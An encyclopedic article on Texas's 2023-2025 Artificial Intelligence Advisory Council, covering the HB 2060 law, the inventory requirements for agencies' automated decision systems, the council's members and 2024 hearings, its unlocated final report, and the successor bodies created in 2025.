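# The Texas Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council: its members, its work and the bodies that followed it

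## The 2023 law: seats, duties and deadlines

The Texas Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council was a seven-member state body that studied how Texas state agencies used artificial intelligence (AI). The Texas Legislature created it in 2023 through House Bill 2060 (HB 2060), and the same law abolished it on 1 January 2025. The council had to review agencies' automated decision systems, judge whether the state needed a code of ethics for AI, and report to the legislature. It is a different body from the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council (the Texas AI Council), which also has seven members but was created by a later law, House Bill 149, in force since 1 January 2026. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) of House Bill 149 lists Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who also wrote HB 2060, as its lead author.

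The law's seats and deadlines reflect how Texas government works. The governor appoints people to many state boards, but legislation often lets the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House fill some of the seats. Voters elect the lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, separately from the governor. House members choose the speaker, who presides over the House. The legislature meets in regular session starting in January of odd-numbered years, so a body created in one session has about a year and a half to work before the next one begins.

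The state's technology agency is the Department of Information Resources, or DIR. Its *2023-2027 Agency Strategic Plan Quick Reference* (2022) gives the agency's mission as leading the state's technology strategy, protecting its technology infrastructure and offering cost-effective services to all levels of government. DIR arranges purchasing contracts, data centre services and cloud services that other public bodies use, according to Industry Insider's *Profiles in Government*. In 2023 it also ran statewide cybersecurity programmes, which have since moved to another agency, Texas Cyber Command, according to the reporter Chandler Treon. Most agencies have their own technology teams, so DIR does not run every agency's computers. In 2023 nobody kept a full list of the AI that agencies used.

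### Why lawmakers wanted a council, and how the bill passed

In 2019 the legislature passed Senate Bill 64, which encouraged state agencies to consider AI. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023) of HB 2060 gives the sponsors' view that agencies then adopted the technology, but the legislature had "very few oversight tools" to check that they did so responsibly. The sponsors' example was Larry, a chatbot that the Texas Workforce Commission used in 2020 to help clear a backlog of unemployment claims. Larry matched each question to one of a set of answers that staff had written in advance, according to Undark's *In Texas, Use of AI in Government Comes Under Scrutiny*, a republished Texas Tribune article. Larry answered more than 21 million questions before a second version replaced it.

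The best figures then available came from a survey of about 80 state agencies by the Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR). In DIR's *2022 Biennial Performance Report* (2022), over a third of agencies said that they had already deployed "some form of intelligent automated solutions". Asked how mature their use was, 85% placed themselves in the initial stages, meaning that they had no repeatable, defined process for using AI. These figures were imprecise, because the agencies assessed themselves and the category was broad enough to include a chatbot or a fraud detector. Legislators also could not tell from the percentages which systems affected residents' benefits.

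DIR had opened a centre in 2020 to help agencies adopt AI, but participation was voluntary. According to the House Research Organization's *Creating the artificial intelligence advisory council* (2023), supporters of the bill argued that many agencies had no connection to DIR's services, so only a compulsory inventory would give lawmakers the full picture. They also warned that AI could infringe liberties and perpetuate biases. The critics it describes did not dispute these concerns, but said a new, specialised state entity was not necessarily the best way to address them.

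Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, filed the bill on 8 February 2023. LegiScan's *TX HB2060* (2023) lists four other House authors, the Republicans Shelby Slawson and David Cook and the Democrats Suleman Lalani and Mihaela Plesa. Senator Tan Parker, a Republican, sponsored the bill in the Senate, with the Democrat Judith Zaffirini as co-sponsor. The House State Affairs Committee backed it 11 to 0, and the full House passed it 137 to 10 on 20 April. The Texas House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2023) lists the ten opponents as Cain, Gates, Harrison, Hayes, Isaac, Schofield, Tepper, Toth, Vasut and Wilson. The vote record in Grassroots Priorities' *HB2060* (2023) shows that all ten were Republicans, though 74 other Republicans voted yes.

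The Senate then passed the bill on 24 May by 30 votes to 1. The only opponent, the Republican senator Middleton, had voted for it in committee five days earlier, according to the committee's print of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2060* (2023). Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 12 June. LegiScan lists a Senate vote of 31 to 0 and a signature on 13 June, but the certificate on the final act gives 30 to 1, and the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Establishes New Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (2023), a press release of 13 June, dates the signing to 12 June. In that release Abbott gave two reasons for the law, the protection of Texans' "privacy and basic civil liberties" and the state's standing as a leader in technology. Because more than two-thirds of each house's members had voted for the act, it took effect at once instead of on 1 September.

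### Seven seats and three duties

The enrolled act, meaning the final text that both houses approved, is the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2060*. It gave the speaker one seat to fill with a member of the House and the lieutenant governor one to fill with a senator. DIR's executive director held a third seat, or could send a designee. The governor filled the other four, and for each of them the act fixed the expertise:

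- an academic specialising in ethics, from a public or private institution of higher education;
- an academic specialising in AI systems, also from such an institution;
- an expert on how law enforcement uses AI systems;
- an expert in constitutional and legal rights.

The governor chose a majority of the members but not the co-chairs. The act gave those positions to the two legislators and had the council meet only when they called a meeting. It reserved no seat for a technology company, a member of the public whom an agency's system might affect, or any agency other than DIR.

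The council's seven members received no pay. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2060* (2023), as Capriglione introduced it, let them claim expenses, but the House committee removed that right. The committee also let the council meet by telephone or video, provided that the meetings were open to the public, announced in advance and recorded, and that people could listen at a physical location. DIR had to provide administrative support. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 88th Legislative Regular Session* (2023) projected no significant cost and assumed that existing resources would cover any expense.

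The act required the council to "study and monitor" the AI systems that state agencies developed, employed or procured. As part of this work, the council had to assess the need for a state code of ethics for AI in state government. It also had to review the inventories that agencies submitted, considering the systems' effect on residents' constitutional or legal rights and their benefits, liabilities and risks for the state. Finally, it had to recommend steps that agencies could take without further legislation.

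### What counted as an automated decision system

HB 2060 defines AI and automated decision systems separately, and the difference affects what agencies had to disclose. Under the act, an AI system takes in data about its environment, interprets it in order to act or to imitate intelligent behaviour, and learns by analysing how its earlier actions changed that environment. Read strictly, this excludes a model that a vendor trains once and never updates. The inventory covered automated decision systems, and the act defines such a system as an algorithm that "uses data-based analytics to make or support governmental decisions, judgments, or conclusions". It may use machine learning but need not, so a fixed formula that ranks tax returns for audit would qualify.

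The second definition covers a broad range of techniques but a narrower range of uses. An agency could have argued that it excluded Larry, the sponsors' own example, because a program that picks a prewritten answer to a question does not obviously make or support a governmental decision.

The act then divides automated decision systems into "final" systems, which make decisions without human intervention, and "support" systems, which give information to a person who decides. The distinction depends on the formal arrangement, so a system whose results a caseworker must approve is a support system even if the caseworker approves nearly all of them.

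### An inventory report, item by item

Every agency in the executive and legislative branches that used state appropriations had to report each system it was developing, using or procuring. Courts, cities and counties did not have to report. The council's general duty to study, however, covered state agencies in the executive and judicial branches, according to the House State Affairs Committee's *Bill Analysis*.

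Benefits screening makes a good test case, because it is the sort of use that worried outside researchers. Samantha Shorey of the University of Texas at Austin told the Texas Tribune that she was cautious about AI helping to determine who qualifies for social services. Suppose, then, that an agency buys an invented tool that scores applications for food aid by how likely each household is to qualify. The act required a description of nine things:

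1. The name of the tool and its vendor.
2. Its general capabilities, including foreseeable ones beyond the planned use. The same scores might help investigators pick out suspected fraud, and the agency would have to mention that. It would also have to explain whether the tool could decide independently, and how such decisions would affect residents.
3. The types of data that go in, such as income, household size and employment history.
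4. How that data comes into being and reaches the tool: applicants type some of it into a form, employers report wages, and software matches the two.
5. The types of data likely to come out, here a score for each household and perhaps a code for the main reason behind it.
6. Whether an independent third party has tested the tool, whether it has a known bias, or whether it is untested for bias.
7. Its purpose and proposed use. The agency would name the decision (eligibility for food aid), set out the expected benefits with any supporting research, and classify the tool. If a caseworker reads the score and then decides, it is a support system. If the agency lets the tool reject low scorers automatically, it is a final one.
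8. How the agency stores and processes the data securely, and whether it means to share the data or the tool with anyone else, and why.
9. The money: purchase price, running costs such as licences and staff, expected savings, and sources of funding, including anything that a vendor provides free.

In *The AI Advisory Council*, Texas 2036, a policy group that had registered in support of the bill, gave particular attention to the sixth item. It required disclosure but not testing. An agency that wrote "untested for bias" beside its food-aid tool had complied in full and could go on using the tool. Even so, the answer would have been new information, because until then no specific Texas rule made agencies disclose what kinds of technology they used or how they used them.

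Each inventory went to DIR, to the Advisory Council and to the House and Senate committees responsible for state agencies' information technology. The act did not require anyone to publish the inventories.

### The final report and the calendar

The council had to use these inventories to prepare a report to the legislature. It had to summarise the findings of the inventories and the recommendations of relevant national bodies, and assess how the state's use of AI affected residents' liberty, finances, livelihood and privacy. It also had to recommend any policies necessary to protect residents' privacy and interests, to keep them free from unfair discrimination that AI caused or made worse, and to promote the development of ethical AI in state government. Lalani's House floor amendment added recommendations on "workforce knowledge of artificial intelligence technology". The council could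 include anything else it thought relevant.

The act set six dates:

- 1 October 2023: the last day for the governor, lieutenant governor and speaker to make their appointments.
- 1 November 2023: the last day for the council's first meeting.
- 1 March 2024: the deadline for the council, in consultation with DIR, to settle the form and contents of the inventory report and how agencies should submit it.
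- 1 July 2024: the deadline for agencies to submit their inventories.
- 1 December 2024: the deadline for the council's report to the legislature.
- 1 January 2025: the abolition of the council and the expiry of its part of the Government Code.

The introduced bill had given the council until 1 January 2024 to design the form. Moving the deadline to March gave the new council two more months, but left the agencies with four months to fill in the form instead of six. The council then had five months to read the results and write its report. It would cease to exist about two weeks before the legislature convened in mid-January 2025, so lawmakers could not question the council itself about the report. They could still ask the two co-chairs, if both were still in office.

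### The limits of its power

The council's role was almost entirely advisory, and its recommendations were not binding. The Senate Research Center found that the bill did not expressly grant new rulemaking authority to any state officer, institution or agency. Under the act, the council could not order changes to a system, have one switched off, or compel an agency to hand over more than the inventory contained. The reporting form, which agencies had to use, was the closest the council came to giving an instruction, but the act set no penalty for filling it in badly or failing to send it.

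## The members and the two co-chairs

HB 2060 gave the governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker until 1 October 2023 to fill their seats, and all three missed the deadline. Governor Greg Abbott named his four members on 23 February 2024, almost five months late, in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Four To Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (2024), which gives no reason for the delay. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick and Speaker Dade Phelan chose their members the same month, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers and agency leaders experiment, ponder policies for an AI future* (2024). Both had done so by 26 February, when the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, congratulated all three officials in a press release, *TPPF Commends Governor Greg Abbott, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick* (2024).

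Because the council started late, its members had about nine months to produce their report instead of the fourteen the law had allowed. The deadline for its first meeting had passed in November, and the deadline for settling the inventory form was a week away.

| Member | Who chose the member | Post at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Giovanni Capriglione (co-chair) | Speaker Dade Phelan | State representative, Republican, Southlake |
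| Tan Parker (co-chair) | Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick | State senator, Republican, Flower Mound |
| Amanda Crawford | Nobody: the seat came with her office | Executive director of DIR and state chief information officer |
| John Bash | Governor Greg Abbott | Co-managing partner, Austin office of the law firm Quinn Emanuel |
| Mark Stone | Governor Greg Abbott | Chief information officer, Texas A&M University System |
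| Dean Teffer | Governor Greg Abbott | Cybersecurity executive in Austin |
| Angela Wilkins | Governor Greg Abbott | Executive director, Ken Kennedy Institute, Rice University |

Abbott's four appointees served at his pleasure, so he could have replaced any of them at any time.

### Giovanni Capriglione

Capriglione and Parker had carried HB 2060 through the House and the Senate, and they ran the council it created. They could also file bills based on its findings, which the other five members could not do.

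Capriglione first won his House seat in 2012, according to *Giovanni Capriglione*, a profile by ATPE, an association of Texas teachers. He worked on the security of state computers for years before he wrote a bill about AI. In 2017 legislators of both parties passed cybersecurity laws for state agencies and universities. *Cyberdefense for Texas State Government* (Benton, 2019) reports that Capriglione thought these laws were obviously needed because the state still relied on hardware and software from the 1980s. In April 2018 Joe Straus, then speaker, made him chairman of the five-member Texas House Select Committee on Cybersecurity. Its subjects included every state agency's information security plan.

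His House Bill 3875 followed a year later and required agencies to make sure their larger technology purchases would work with cloud services. An agency could exempt a purchase, but it had to report the exemption to the Legislative Budget Board and a state quality assurance team two weeks beforehand, according to the Texas Department of Information Resources' *2019 Technology Legislation* (2019). HB 2060 took much the same approach, relying more on disclosure than on restrictions.

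While Capriglione was co-chair, Phelan also chose him to lead the House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies. The National Law Review reported that the committee's members were to review advances in AI and their economic, ethical and societal implications. This gave the committee a wider subject than the Advisory Council and let it look well beyond state agencies.

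Capriglione's public remarks in the council's first weeks were mostly about efficiency. On 21 March 2024, a few hours after the council's first substantive meeting, he and Parker sat on a panel at the Texas Public Policy Foundation's policy summit. Capriglione described an agency that had cut invoice processing from two or three weeks to 13 seconds. "It's more accurate. It's faster," he said, according to The Texas Tribune, which gave no error rates for either method. An accountant can correct a misread invoice, but a wrong decision about unemployment benefit may leave a household without money, so we can infer little from this example about how Capriglione would have weighed speed against the rights that HB 2060 required the council to consider.

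Parker told the same audience that the morning's meeting had produced at least seven or eight ideas for bills, and Capriglione put the number at ten or a dozen. The Texas Tribune listed possibilities that included choosing an agency to write the state's AI policy, creating a separate office to do so, and adopting new measures on data privacy and cybersecurity.

In 2025 Capriglione wrote HB 149, and LegiPlex's *Giovanni Capriglione 2025* (2025) also lists him as a sponsor of Parker's SB 1964. By that summer he chaired the House's Innovation and Technology Caucus and its new committee on government efficiency, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. In June 2025 he said he would run for re-election, but he changed his mind the following month, according to The Texas Tribune's *Rep. Giovanni Capriglione, first Texas DOGE chair, will not seek reelection* (2025). He keeps his seat until his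 term ends in January 2027.

### Tan Parker

In his statement naming Senator Parker to the council, Patrick said he wanted agencies to "keep up and adapt with the latest technology" (Office of the Texas Lieutenant Governor, 2024). Parker put more weight on the risks.

He explained his position in the spring of 2024 to Nicole Ward, a data journalist at the Dallas Regional Chamber, a business group. In Dallas Innovates' *Learning Before Legislating in Texas’ AI Advisory Council*, he told her that AI would affect every aspect of civilisation and that he wanted to study it thoroughly before legislating. He called himself a "free-market, free-enterprise guy" who tried to minimise regulation, but thought that AI had serious downsides and that "some regulation will be necessary". That position is slightly at odds with the seven or eight ideas for bills he had counted after one morning of testimony,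 though counting them did not commit him to passing any.

Parker was most specific about the Texas Workforce Commission, the agency behind the chatbot Larry. He did not want the commission to become an all-bot operation. People looking for work were often struggling, he argued, and the state had to keep "a human touch and a human presence" in the service. His position was firmer than HB 2060, which only required agencies to disclose whether a system made decisions without human intervention. But Parker did not explain how much human involvement would be enough. A staff member who answers the phone when the chatbot fails and a caseworker who reviews every decision would both provide a human presence, but they would protect applicants to very different degrees.

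The law directed the council to assess whether state government needed a code of ethics, and Parker seems to have decided early that it did. In his press release on the day of the March meeting, the Texas Senate's *Texas AI Advisory Council Advances AI Governance* (2024), he already expected the testimony to guide "the development of a code of ethics". He also expressed a very general hope for "innovation balanced with accountability".

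He wanted other states, and eventually Congress, to follow Texas on AI. His model was Jenna's Law, a 2009 Texas law that requires schools to train staff to recognise child abuse. At the time, US Senator John Cornyn was trying to extend the law nationwide. Ward cites a study in which educators reported suspected abuse almost four times as often after the training.

Parker filed SB 1964 in March 2025. He presented it as a way to make government's use of AI more effective and more accountable (Office of Senator Tan Parker, *Senator Tan Parker Introduces Legislation*, 2025), and he included local governments, which HB 2060 had left out of its inventory. He is still a senator, and Patrick has since made him chair of the Transportation Committee (Office of the Texas Lieutenant Governor, *Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick Announces New Chairs of Standing Committees*). The post keeps him connected to the subject,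 because the state transportation department was one of the first agencies to describe its AI to the council.

### Amanda Crawford

Crawford had led DIR since 2019. She trained as a lawyer and had been general counsel and deputy attorney general for administration at the state attorney general's office. Under her, DIR led the state's response to a 2019 ransomware attack on more than 20 local government bodies, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. She had also been president of the National Association of State Chief Information Officers.

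She knew more than any other member about how agencies bought and ran their technology, but she also had the most obvious conflict of roles. Her agency, DIR, provided the council's staff support, helped design the inventory form and received the completed inventories. It also arranged contracts through which agencies bought technology, and its finances came to more than $6 billion a year by the time she left, according to InsureReinsure (2026), an insurance-law site. DIR therefore had an interest in how the council judged the state's use of AI.

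Crawford has emphasised that AI is driving stronger data governance, meaning firmer rules for how an organisation keeps, checks and shares its data. Abbott named her commissioner of insurance on 8 January 2026 (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Appoints Crawford As Commissioner Of Insurance*, 2026). She took up the post on 3 February, and her term runs to 1 February 2027. Tony Sauerhoff replaced her at DIR, first as interim director and then permanently, according to GovTech's *Tony Sauerhoff Confirmed as State CIO, DIR Executive Director*.

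### The governor's four appointees and their seats

Abbott did not announce which of his appointees filled which of the four expert seats, so they can only be matched by inference from their careers. The law, as FindLaw reproduces it, required the ethics seat and the AI seat each to go to an "academic professional" employed by a college or university. The governor's announcement listed university jobs only for Wilkins and Stone, which leaves Bash and Teffer for the seats on legal rights and law enforcement.

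Wilkins's seat is the easiest to infer, and it was almost certainly the AI seat. She ran Rice University's institute for research on AI, data and computing, had a doctorate in theoretical physics, and had spent more than a decade at Baylor College of Medicine working on AI and health.

That would make Stone the ethics specialist. He was better qualified for the role than his job title suggests, with a doctorate in ethics from Midwestern Baptist Theological Seminary and a part-time teaching post at Spurgeon College. But his main work was running technology for a university system, where he had spent 11 years, and a reader of the statute might have expected a professor who published on ethics. Stone would have better fit the wording of House Bill 3808, an unsuccessful 2025 proposal that would have required only "an expert on ethics", in the text reproduced by LegiPlex (2025). Commenting on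 his appointment, he told the Texas A&M University System that Abbott was wise to focus on "how the state can best adapt to and use AI".

Bash could have filled either of the remaining seats, the one for law enforcement or the one for constitutional and legal rights. He was the US attorney, or chief federal prosecutor, for the Western District of Texas from 2017 to 2020. Before that, he argued ten cases before the US Supreme Court for the federal government and clerked for Justice Antonin Scalia and for Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge.

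Teffer probably held the law enforcement seat, because his background fits the rights seat poorly. He had a master's degree in physics and a doctorate in computer engineering, and he served on an AI policy subcommittee of IEEE-USA, a professional body for engineers. The governor's office described him as most recently a vice president of IronNet Cybersecurity, while the reporter Rae DeShong, in *Capriglione and Parker to Co-Chair AI Advisory Council*, described him as chief technology officer of another security company, Cyber Sainik. Neither account suggests that he had the legal training that would suit the rights seat, but neither mentions work with the police. Cybersecurity specialists and police analysts may both use software to find suspicious patterns in data, but a specialist in network attacks does not necessarily know how officers use facial recognition or what happens after a false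 match. Bash's experience as a prosecutor would have filled part of that gap, whichever seat he held.

The announcements include no statements on AI policy from Bash, Teffer or Wilkins.

### Which interests had a seat

HB 2060 reserved no place for the technology industry, but Wilkins had founded an AI company and advised several other companies on using AI, and Teffer had made his career in security firms. Crawford and Stone managed technology for large public bodies. Ward's article calls all five members outside the legislature "public members", a loose term for a state agency head and a state university system's chief information officer.

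Both legislators were Republicans, as were the three officials who made the appointments. The Democrats who helped write or sponsor HB 2060 had no seat, whereas Capriglione's House select committee included two Democrats, Oscar Longoria and Armando Walle. None of the published biographies of the other five members mentions work for a group that represents benefit claimants or consumers. People from such groups could testify at the council's hearings but had no part in deciding its recommendations. This matters because the law asked the council to judge how AI affected residents' liberty, finances and livelihood, and a caseworker or claimant might notice problems that an agency's inventory would not show.

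The Texas Public Policy Foundation welcomed the appointments. David Dunmoyer, who ran its technology campaign, complained that agencies had for years used AI without transparency to make decisions affecting taxpayers, and he expected the council to change that. His colleague Zach Whiting wanted more openness about how AI was used in fields from law enforcement to human resources. Both were defending the council's purpose more than its choice of members. The foundation had made AI one of its top legislative priorities for 2025.

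Abbott next filled seats on a state AI body in November 2025, when he named eight people to the Public Sector Board (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board*, 2025). None of the Advisory Council's seven members was among them.

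## The council's work in 2024: hearings, agency inventories and the report

Between March and July 2024 the Advisory Council heard twelve state agencies, three large cities and two county organisations describe how they used AI. The council posted videos of its meetings on its website, but written accounts are sparse, and the first hearing received much fuller coverage than the others.

| Date in 2024 | Witnesses |
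|---|---|
| 21 March | DIR, Department of Transportation, Workforce Commission, Teacher Retirement System |
| May (planned for 8 May) | Texas Education Agency, Employees Retirement System |
| First week of June | Departments of Public Safety, Criminal Justice and Insurance, attorney general's office, Health and Human Services Commission, Department of Family and Protective Services |
| 25 July | Cities of Dallas, San Antonio and Austin, Montgomery County District Attorney's Office, Texas Association of Counties |

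The May row is partly an inference. DeShong's *State Agencies Due to Submit AI Inventories* lists the agencies that testified in March, May and June but doesn't date each one. The two agencies in the May row are those that remain after removing the March and June witnesses.

The council may have met briefly before 21 March, because the Texas Tribune called that day's session the first "substantive" meeting. A page on the City of Austin's data site, *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council Meeting* (2024), dates from 15 March but contains only a short description of HB 2060.

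### What the agencies disclosed in March

The March hearing lasted three hours and began with DIR. John Hoffman, its chief technology officer, said that agencies mostly used AI to become more efficient, because they had limited resources and faced high demands. Jennie Hoelscher, a DIR privacy attorney, said that some agencies had "very restrictive rules" on generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot that produce text on request), while others were "very open" to employees using it.

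These differences made generative AI hard to fit into an inventory of automated decision systems. Copilot becomes a support system when an employee has it summarise an applicant's file before ruling on the claim, because it is then supporting a governmental decision, but not when the same employee asks it to tidy up an email. The agency pays for the same product either way and may not know how each employee uses it. An agency with open rules could therefore have had several support systems in use without listing any.

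The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) gave the most concrete examples. It was testing or using AI to detect road incidents so that it could send crews sooner. Machine learning on its traffic cameras detected crashes, debris and pedestrians on highways, counted vehicles and measured their speed.

TxDOT's incident detector counts as an automated decision system because sending a crew is a governmental decision. It is a decision support system if an operator reads the alert and dispatches the crew, which seems to be how TxDOT uses it, and a final decision system if the software dispatches crews itself. The video analysis is also a support system when it alerts staff to a crash. It is less clear whether software that only counts vehicles qualifies. But the legal definition includes "conclusions" as well as decisions, and a count that engineers used to decide whether to close a lane would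 qualify.

TxDOT has since cut its incident response times by an average of eight minutes, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025). This figure is more informative than most claims about efficiency because it measures how soon help arrives.

The agency in Capriglione's story, which cut invoice processing from two or three weeks to 13 seconds, was probably TxDOT too. Automated invoicing was among the uses TxDOT described that morning. Treon reported that on 1 October its chief information officer told a House committee that a program had cut manual invoice processing from three weeks to 27 seconds. The difference between 13 and 27 seconds hardly matters, but both comparisons may be misleading. Few invoices need three weeks of work, so the older figure probably includes time spent waiting in a queue.

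Whether TxDOT's invoice program is an automated decision system depends on who approves the payment. If the software approves it alone, it makes a final decision to spend public money. If the software checks an invoice against the order and a clerk then approves the payment, it is a support system. A program that only copies the figures into a form arguably falls outside the definition. The published time savings are not enough to determine which kind of program TxDOT has.

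TxDOT also used AI to manage employees' access to its computer systems, which sped up the process when staff joined or left. An agency could reasonably have treated that as office administration and left it out of the inventory. TxDOT's future projects included an analysis of where crashes were likely to occur, which would be a support system if staff used it to decide where to make roads safer.

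By October the department was reviewing the risks of every new technology, including what data it used and what systems it would connect to, so it probably already had some of the information the inventory asked for. It was also running a 300-person trial of Copilot. TxDOT's *2025-2027 AI Strategic Plan* (2024) then set out its priorities and planned uses for the next three years.

The Texas Workforce Commission testified about its chatbot, Larry. Ward wrote in Dallas Innovates that the commission used Larry to screen calls and connect them to the right department, which goes beyond matching questions to prewritten answers. This use probably falls outside the definition too, because routing a call does not decide a claim, but a caller sent to the wrong department could still lose valuable time. The Texas Tribune reported no details of the Teacher Retirement System's testimony.

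Parker told Ward that he was "quite pleased" with the agencies' progress and thoughtfulness. After the hearing, The Texas Tribune listed options for legislation, including putting either an existing agency or a new office in charge of AI policy. This choice mattered more to DIR than the other options did, since DIR was the obvious agency to pick. It already had the staff and contacts, but it would then have written the rules for technology that agencies bought through its own contracts. A new office would have avoided that conflict but added another bureaucracy, which was close to what critics of HB 2060 had objected to in 2023.

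### The agencies with the most power over residents

The June witnesses had far more power over people's lives. They included the agencies that investigate child abuse, decide who qualifies for Medicaid and food aid, police the highways and run the prisons. *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council Meeting 06.06.24* (2024), a notice from the health plan association TAHP, lists all six witnesses and describes the council's task as guiding where agencies should use AI "with or without human oversight".

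That was the right question for these agencies, but we have found no detailed public account of their answers. We know roughly how quickly TxDOT processes an invoice, but we don't know whether the prison system told the council about software that assesses inmates, or whether child protection staff used a program to rank reports of abuse. Such tools would clearly be automated decision systems, but that these agencies testified does not show that they had them.

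Two of the six, the Office of the Attorney General and the Department of Insurance, also appeared before the Senate Committee on Business and Commerce on 27 August. The committee's *Interim Report to the 89th Legislature* (2024) summarises their testimony, which may differ from what they had told the council. The attorney general's staff discussed criminal cases over AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and companies that misuse data. The insurance department reported that 70% of insurers were exploring AI for homeowners' insurance, and said it could require insurers to explain the data behind their underwriting.

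Both agencies mostly described how they regulate AI used by others. A private insurer's pricing model does not belong in a state inventory, even if it costs a resident more than any system the state runs. The Workforce Commission described proposals at the same Senate hearing to help employers write job postings. That use would not normally involve a governmental decision either.

### Cities, counties and Crawford's assessment

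The council's hearing on 25 July covered local government. Rogers (2024), in *Participation in State Legislative AI Advisory Council Hearing*, a memo to Dallas's mayor and city council, reported that the city sent its chief data officer, Brita Andercheck, and its chief information officer, Brian Gardner. They presented the city's current and possible AI projects, how it governs them, and their benefits, risks and liabilities.

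Rogers, who ran the city's government affairs office, said most of the local governments were still exploring and testing AI. She also said legislators at the hearing stressed the importance of a code of ethics. Parker had held that view since March, and by the summer it seems to have been the most settled idea in the council's discussions.

Crawford gave her assessment in an interview recorded on 30 September at a conference of state chief information officers in New Orleans. StateScoop published it in November as *Texas AI advisory meetings are ‘fantastic,’ says CIO Amanda Crawford* (2024). She praised the range of people who had come to explain whether and how they used AI, naming agencies, cities, counties, police departments, higher education and the private sector. She was not a neutral judge, since she sat on the council and her agency supported it.

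StateScoop reported that the council had held five meetings by then, one more than the table shows. The extra one could have been an organisational meeting in early March. But no university or company appears among the known witnesses, so the council may well have held another hearing in August or September.

Ward had written in the spring that the council would hear from the public as well as from agencies. The accounts of the March, June and July hearings mention only invited witnesses, all from public bodies or an organisation that represents them, the Texas Association of Counties. There is no published record of the council hearing from anyone who had lost a benefit or a job because of an agency's software.

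### The inventories

The council's review was weaker because members had to question state agencies without the inventories, which they could have used to prepare questions. All three hearings known to have covered state agencies took place before the inventories were due on 1 July, and the July hearing was for local governments, which did not file any. If an agency's inventory listed a system that its witnesses had not mentioned, the council could have written to the agency or called it back, but there is no public sign that the council did either.

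No results from the inventories appear to be public. The missing figures include:

- how many agencies answered;
- how many systems they listed;
- how many of those systems made final decisions without a person;
- how many an independent party had tested for bias.

In 2022, over a third of about 80 agencies told DIR that they used some form of intelligent automation. If all of those agencies filed, a rough guess is that the council received about 30 inventories listing at least one system, and a department like TxDOT could have listed several. The real number could be lower, because some of that automation made no governmental decisions and the law set no penalty for agencies that ignored the deadline, or higher, because agencies adopted more AI between 2022 and 2024.

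### The report due on 1 December

The council's report should have answered these questions. In March the council expected to publish it in November or December. In September Crawford still planned to publish it in December, with new guidelines and recommendations for lawmakers. But no public copy has turned up online. The Legislative Reference Library of Texas, which collects reports to the legislature, may hold one.

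It is therefore unclear whether the council finished the report on time, or at all. Its findings and its formal answer on whether the state needed a code of ethics are also unknown. Parker's remarks and the July hearing suggest that the council favored a code, but they do not show what it wanted in one or whether all seven members agreed. The laws of 2025 are a poor guide to the missing report, because the co-chairs who wrote them were also hearing about AI from many other people. Capriglione's slides for an *AI Stakeholder Meeting* (2024), from 14 May, list the Advisory Council, with the label "State Uses of AI", as one of five groups or lines of work on AI.

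Three other reports from 2024 are easy to confuse with the council's. The first is the *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024) by the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies. Capriglione chaired that committee too, but its four other members, all state representatives, did not sit on the council. The report is dated 16 May, more than six weeks before the agency inventories were due, so it cannot contain their results.

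The Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR) published its own 2024 Biennial Performance Report in November, shortly before the council's deadline. DIR produces the report every even-numbered year from information agencies provide about their technology in general (DIR, *Biennial Performance Report*). The 2024 edition covers agencies' progress in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years (DIR, *DIR Releases 2024 Biennial Performance Report on State Technology Progress*, 2024). Its first recommendation to lawmakers was a statewide chief data privacy officer, who would help agencies set good practice and teach employees and the public about privacy (Government Technology, *DIR's Legislative Recommendations Include Statewide Privacy Officer*). The council had discussed data privacy in March, but this proposal was DIR's and is not evidence of what the council recommended.

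The interim report of the Texas Senate Committee on Business and Commerce, dated 20 December, recommended a code of ethics for state agencies and DIR standards for certifying the AI systems that agencies bought. It also recommended that every agency publish a report every two years on the AI it used, including the systems' input data and how they reached decisions. Those reports would have made public much of what HB 2060 had let agencies disclose only to the state.

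Patrick had instructed the same committee to "monitor the findings" of the Advisory Council. The committee's report describes the council's task and mentions that DIR gave an update on its work with the council, but it cites no findings or inventory figures. This is only weak evidence that the council's report was late or had not reached the senators, because the committee held its AI hearing in August and may have written most of the chapter before 1 December.

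## What replaced the council: the Texas AI Council and the Public Sector Board

The Advisory Council ceased to exist on 1 January 2025, and no single body took over its work. The legislature that convened two weeks later created two new bodies. Capriglione's HB 149 created the Texas AI Council, which advises on AI in business as well as in government. Parker's SB 1964 created the Public Sector Board and set rules for public bodies' own AI. Another bill would have brought the Advisory Council back under its old name, but it never got out of committee.

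### The attempt to revive the Advisory Council

Representative Brian Harrison, one of the ten House members who voted against HB 2060 in 2023, proposed a similar council two years later in *H.B. No. 3808*. It would have had seven seats allocated in the same way, with two legislators as co-chairs, and agencies would have completed the same nine-item inventory. The deadlines were two years later than those in HB 2060, with inventories due by 1 July 2026 and the council's report by 1 December 2026. The council would have lasted until September 2029, so legislators could have questioned its members about the report during the 2027 session. The first council's end date had made such questioning impossible.

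Two changes may explain why an opponent of HB 2060 wanted to revive its council. HB 2060 had called for any policies necessary to protect residents, while Harrison called for the "least stringent" ones. He also added an AI "learning laboratory", in which agencies, companies, nonprofits and open-source projects could test systems under relaxed rules. Each participant would have signed an agreement limiting the number of users and the area of the test. In return, the state could have offered lower civil penalties and a chance to correct violations before being penalized. Agreements would have lasted one year, with a possible one-year extension.

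An agency could have tried the invented food-aid tool from the discussion of HB 2060 on applicants in one county and told the council how it performed. That would have been better evidence than an inventory, in which the agency only describes its own system. But the timetable was optimistic. Harrison wanted the laboratory running by 1 December 2025, a month after the council's first meeting, and in 2023 the state's leaders had been almost five months late just in choosing members.

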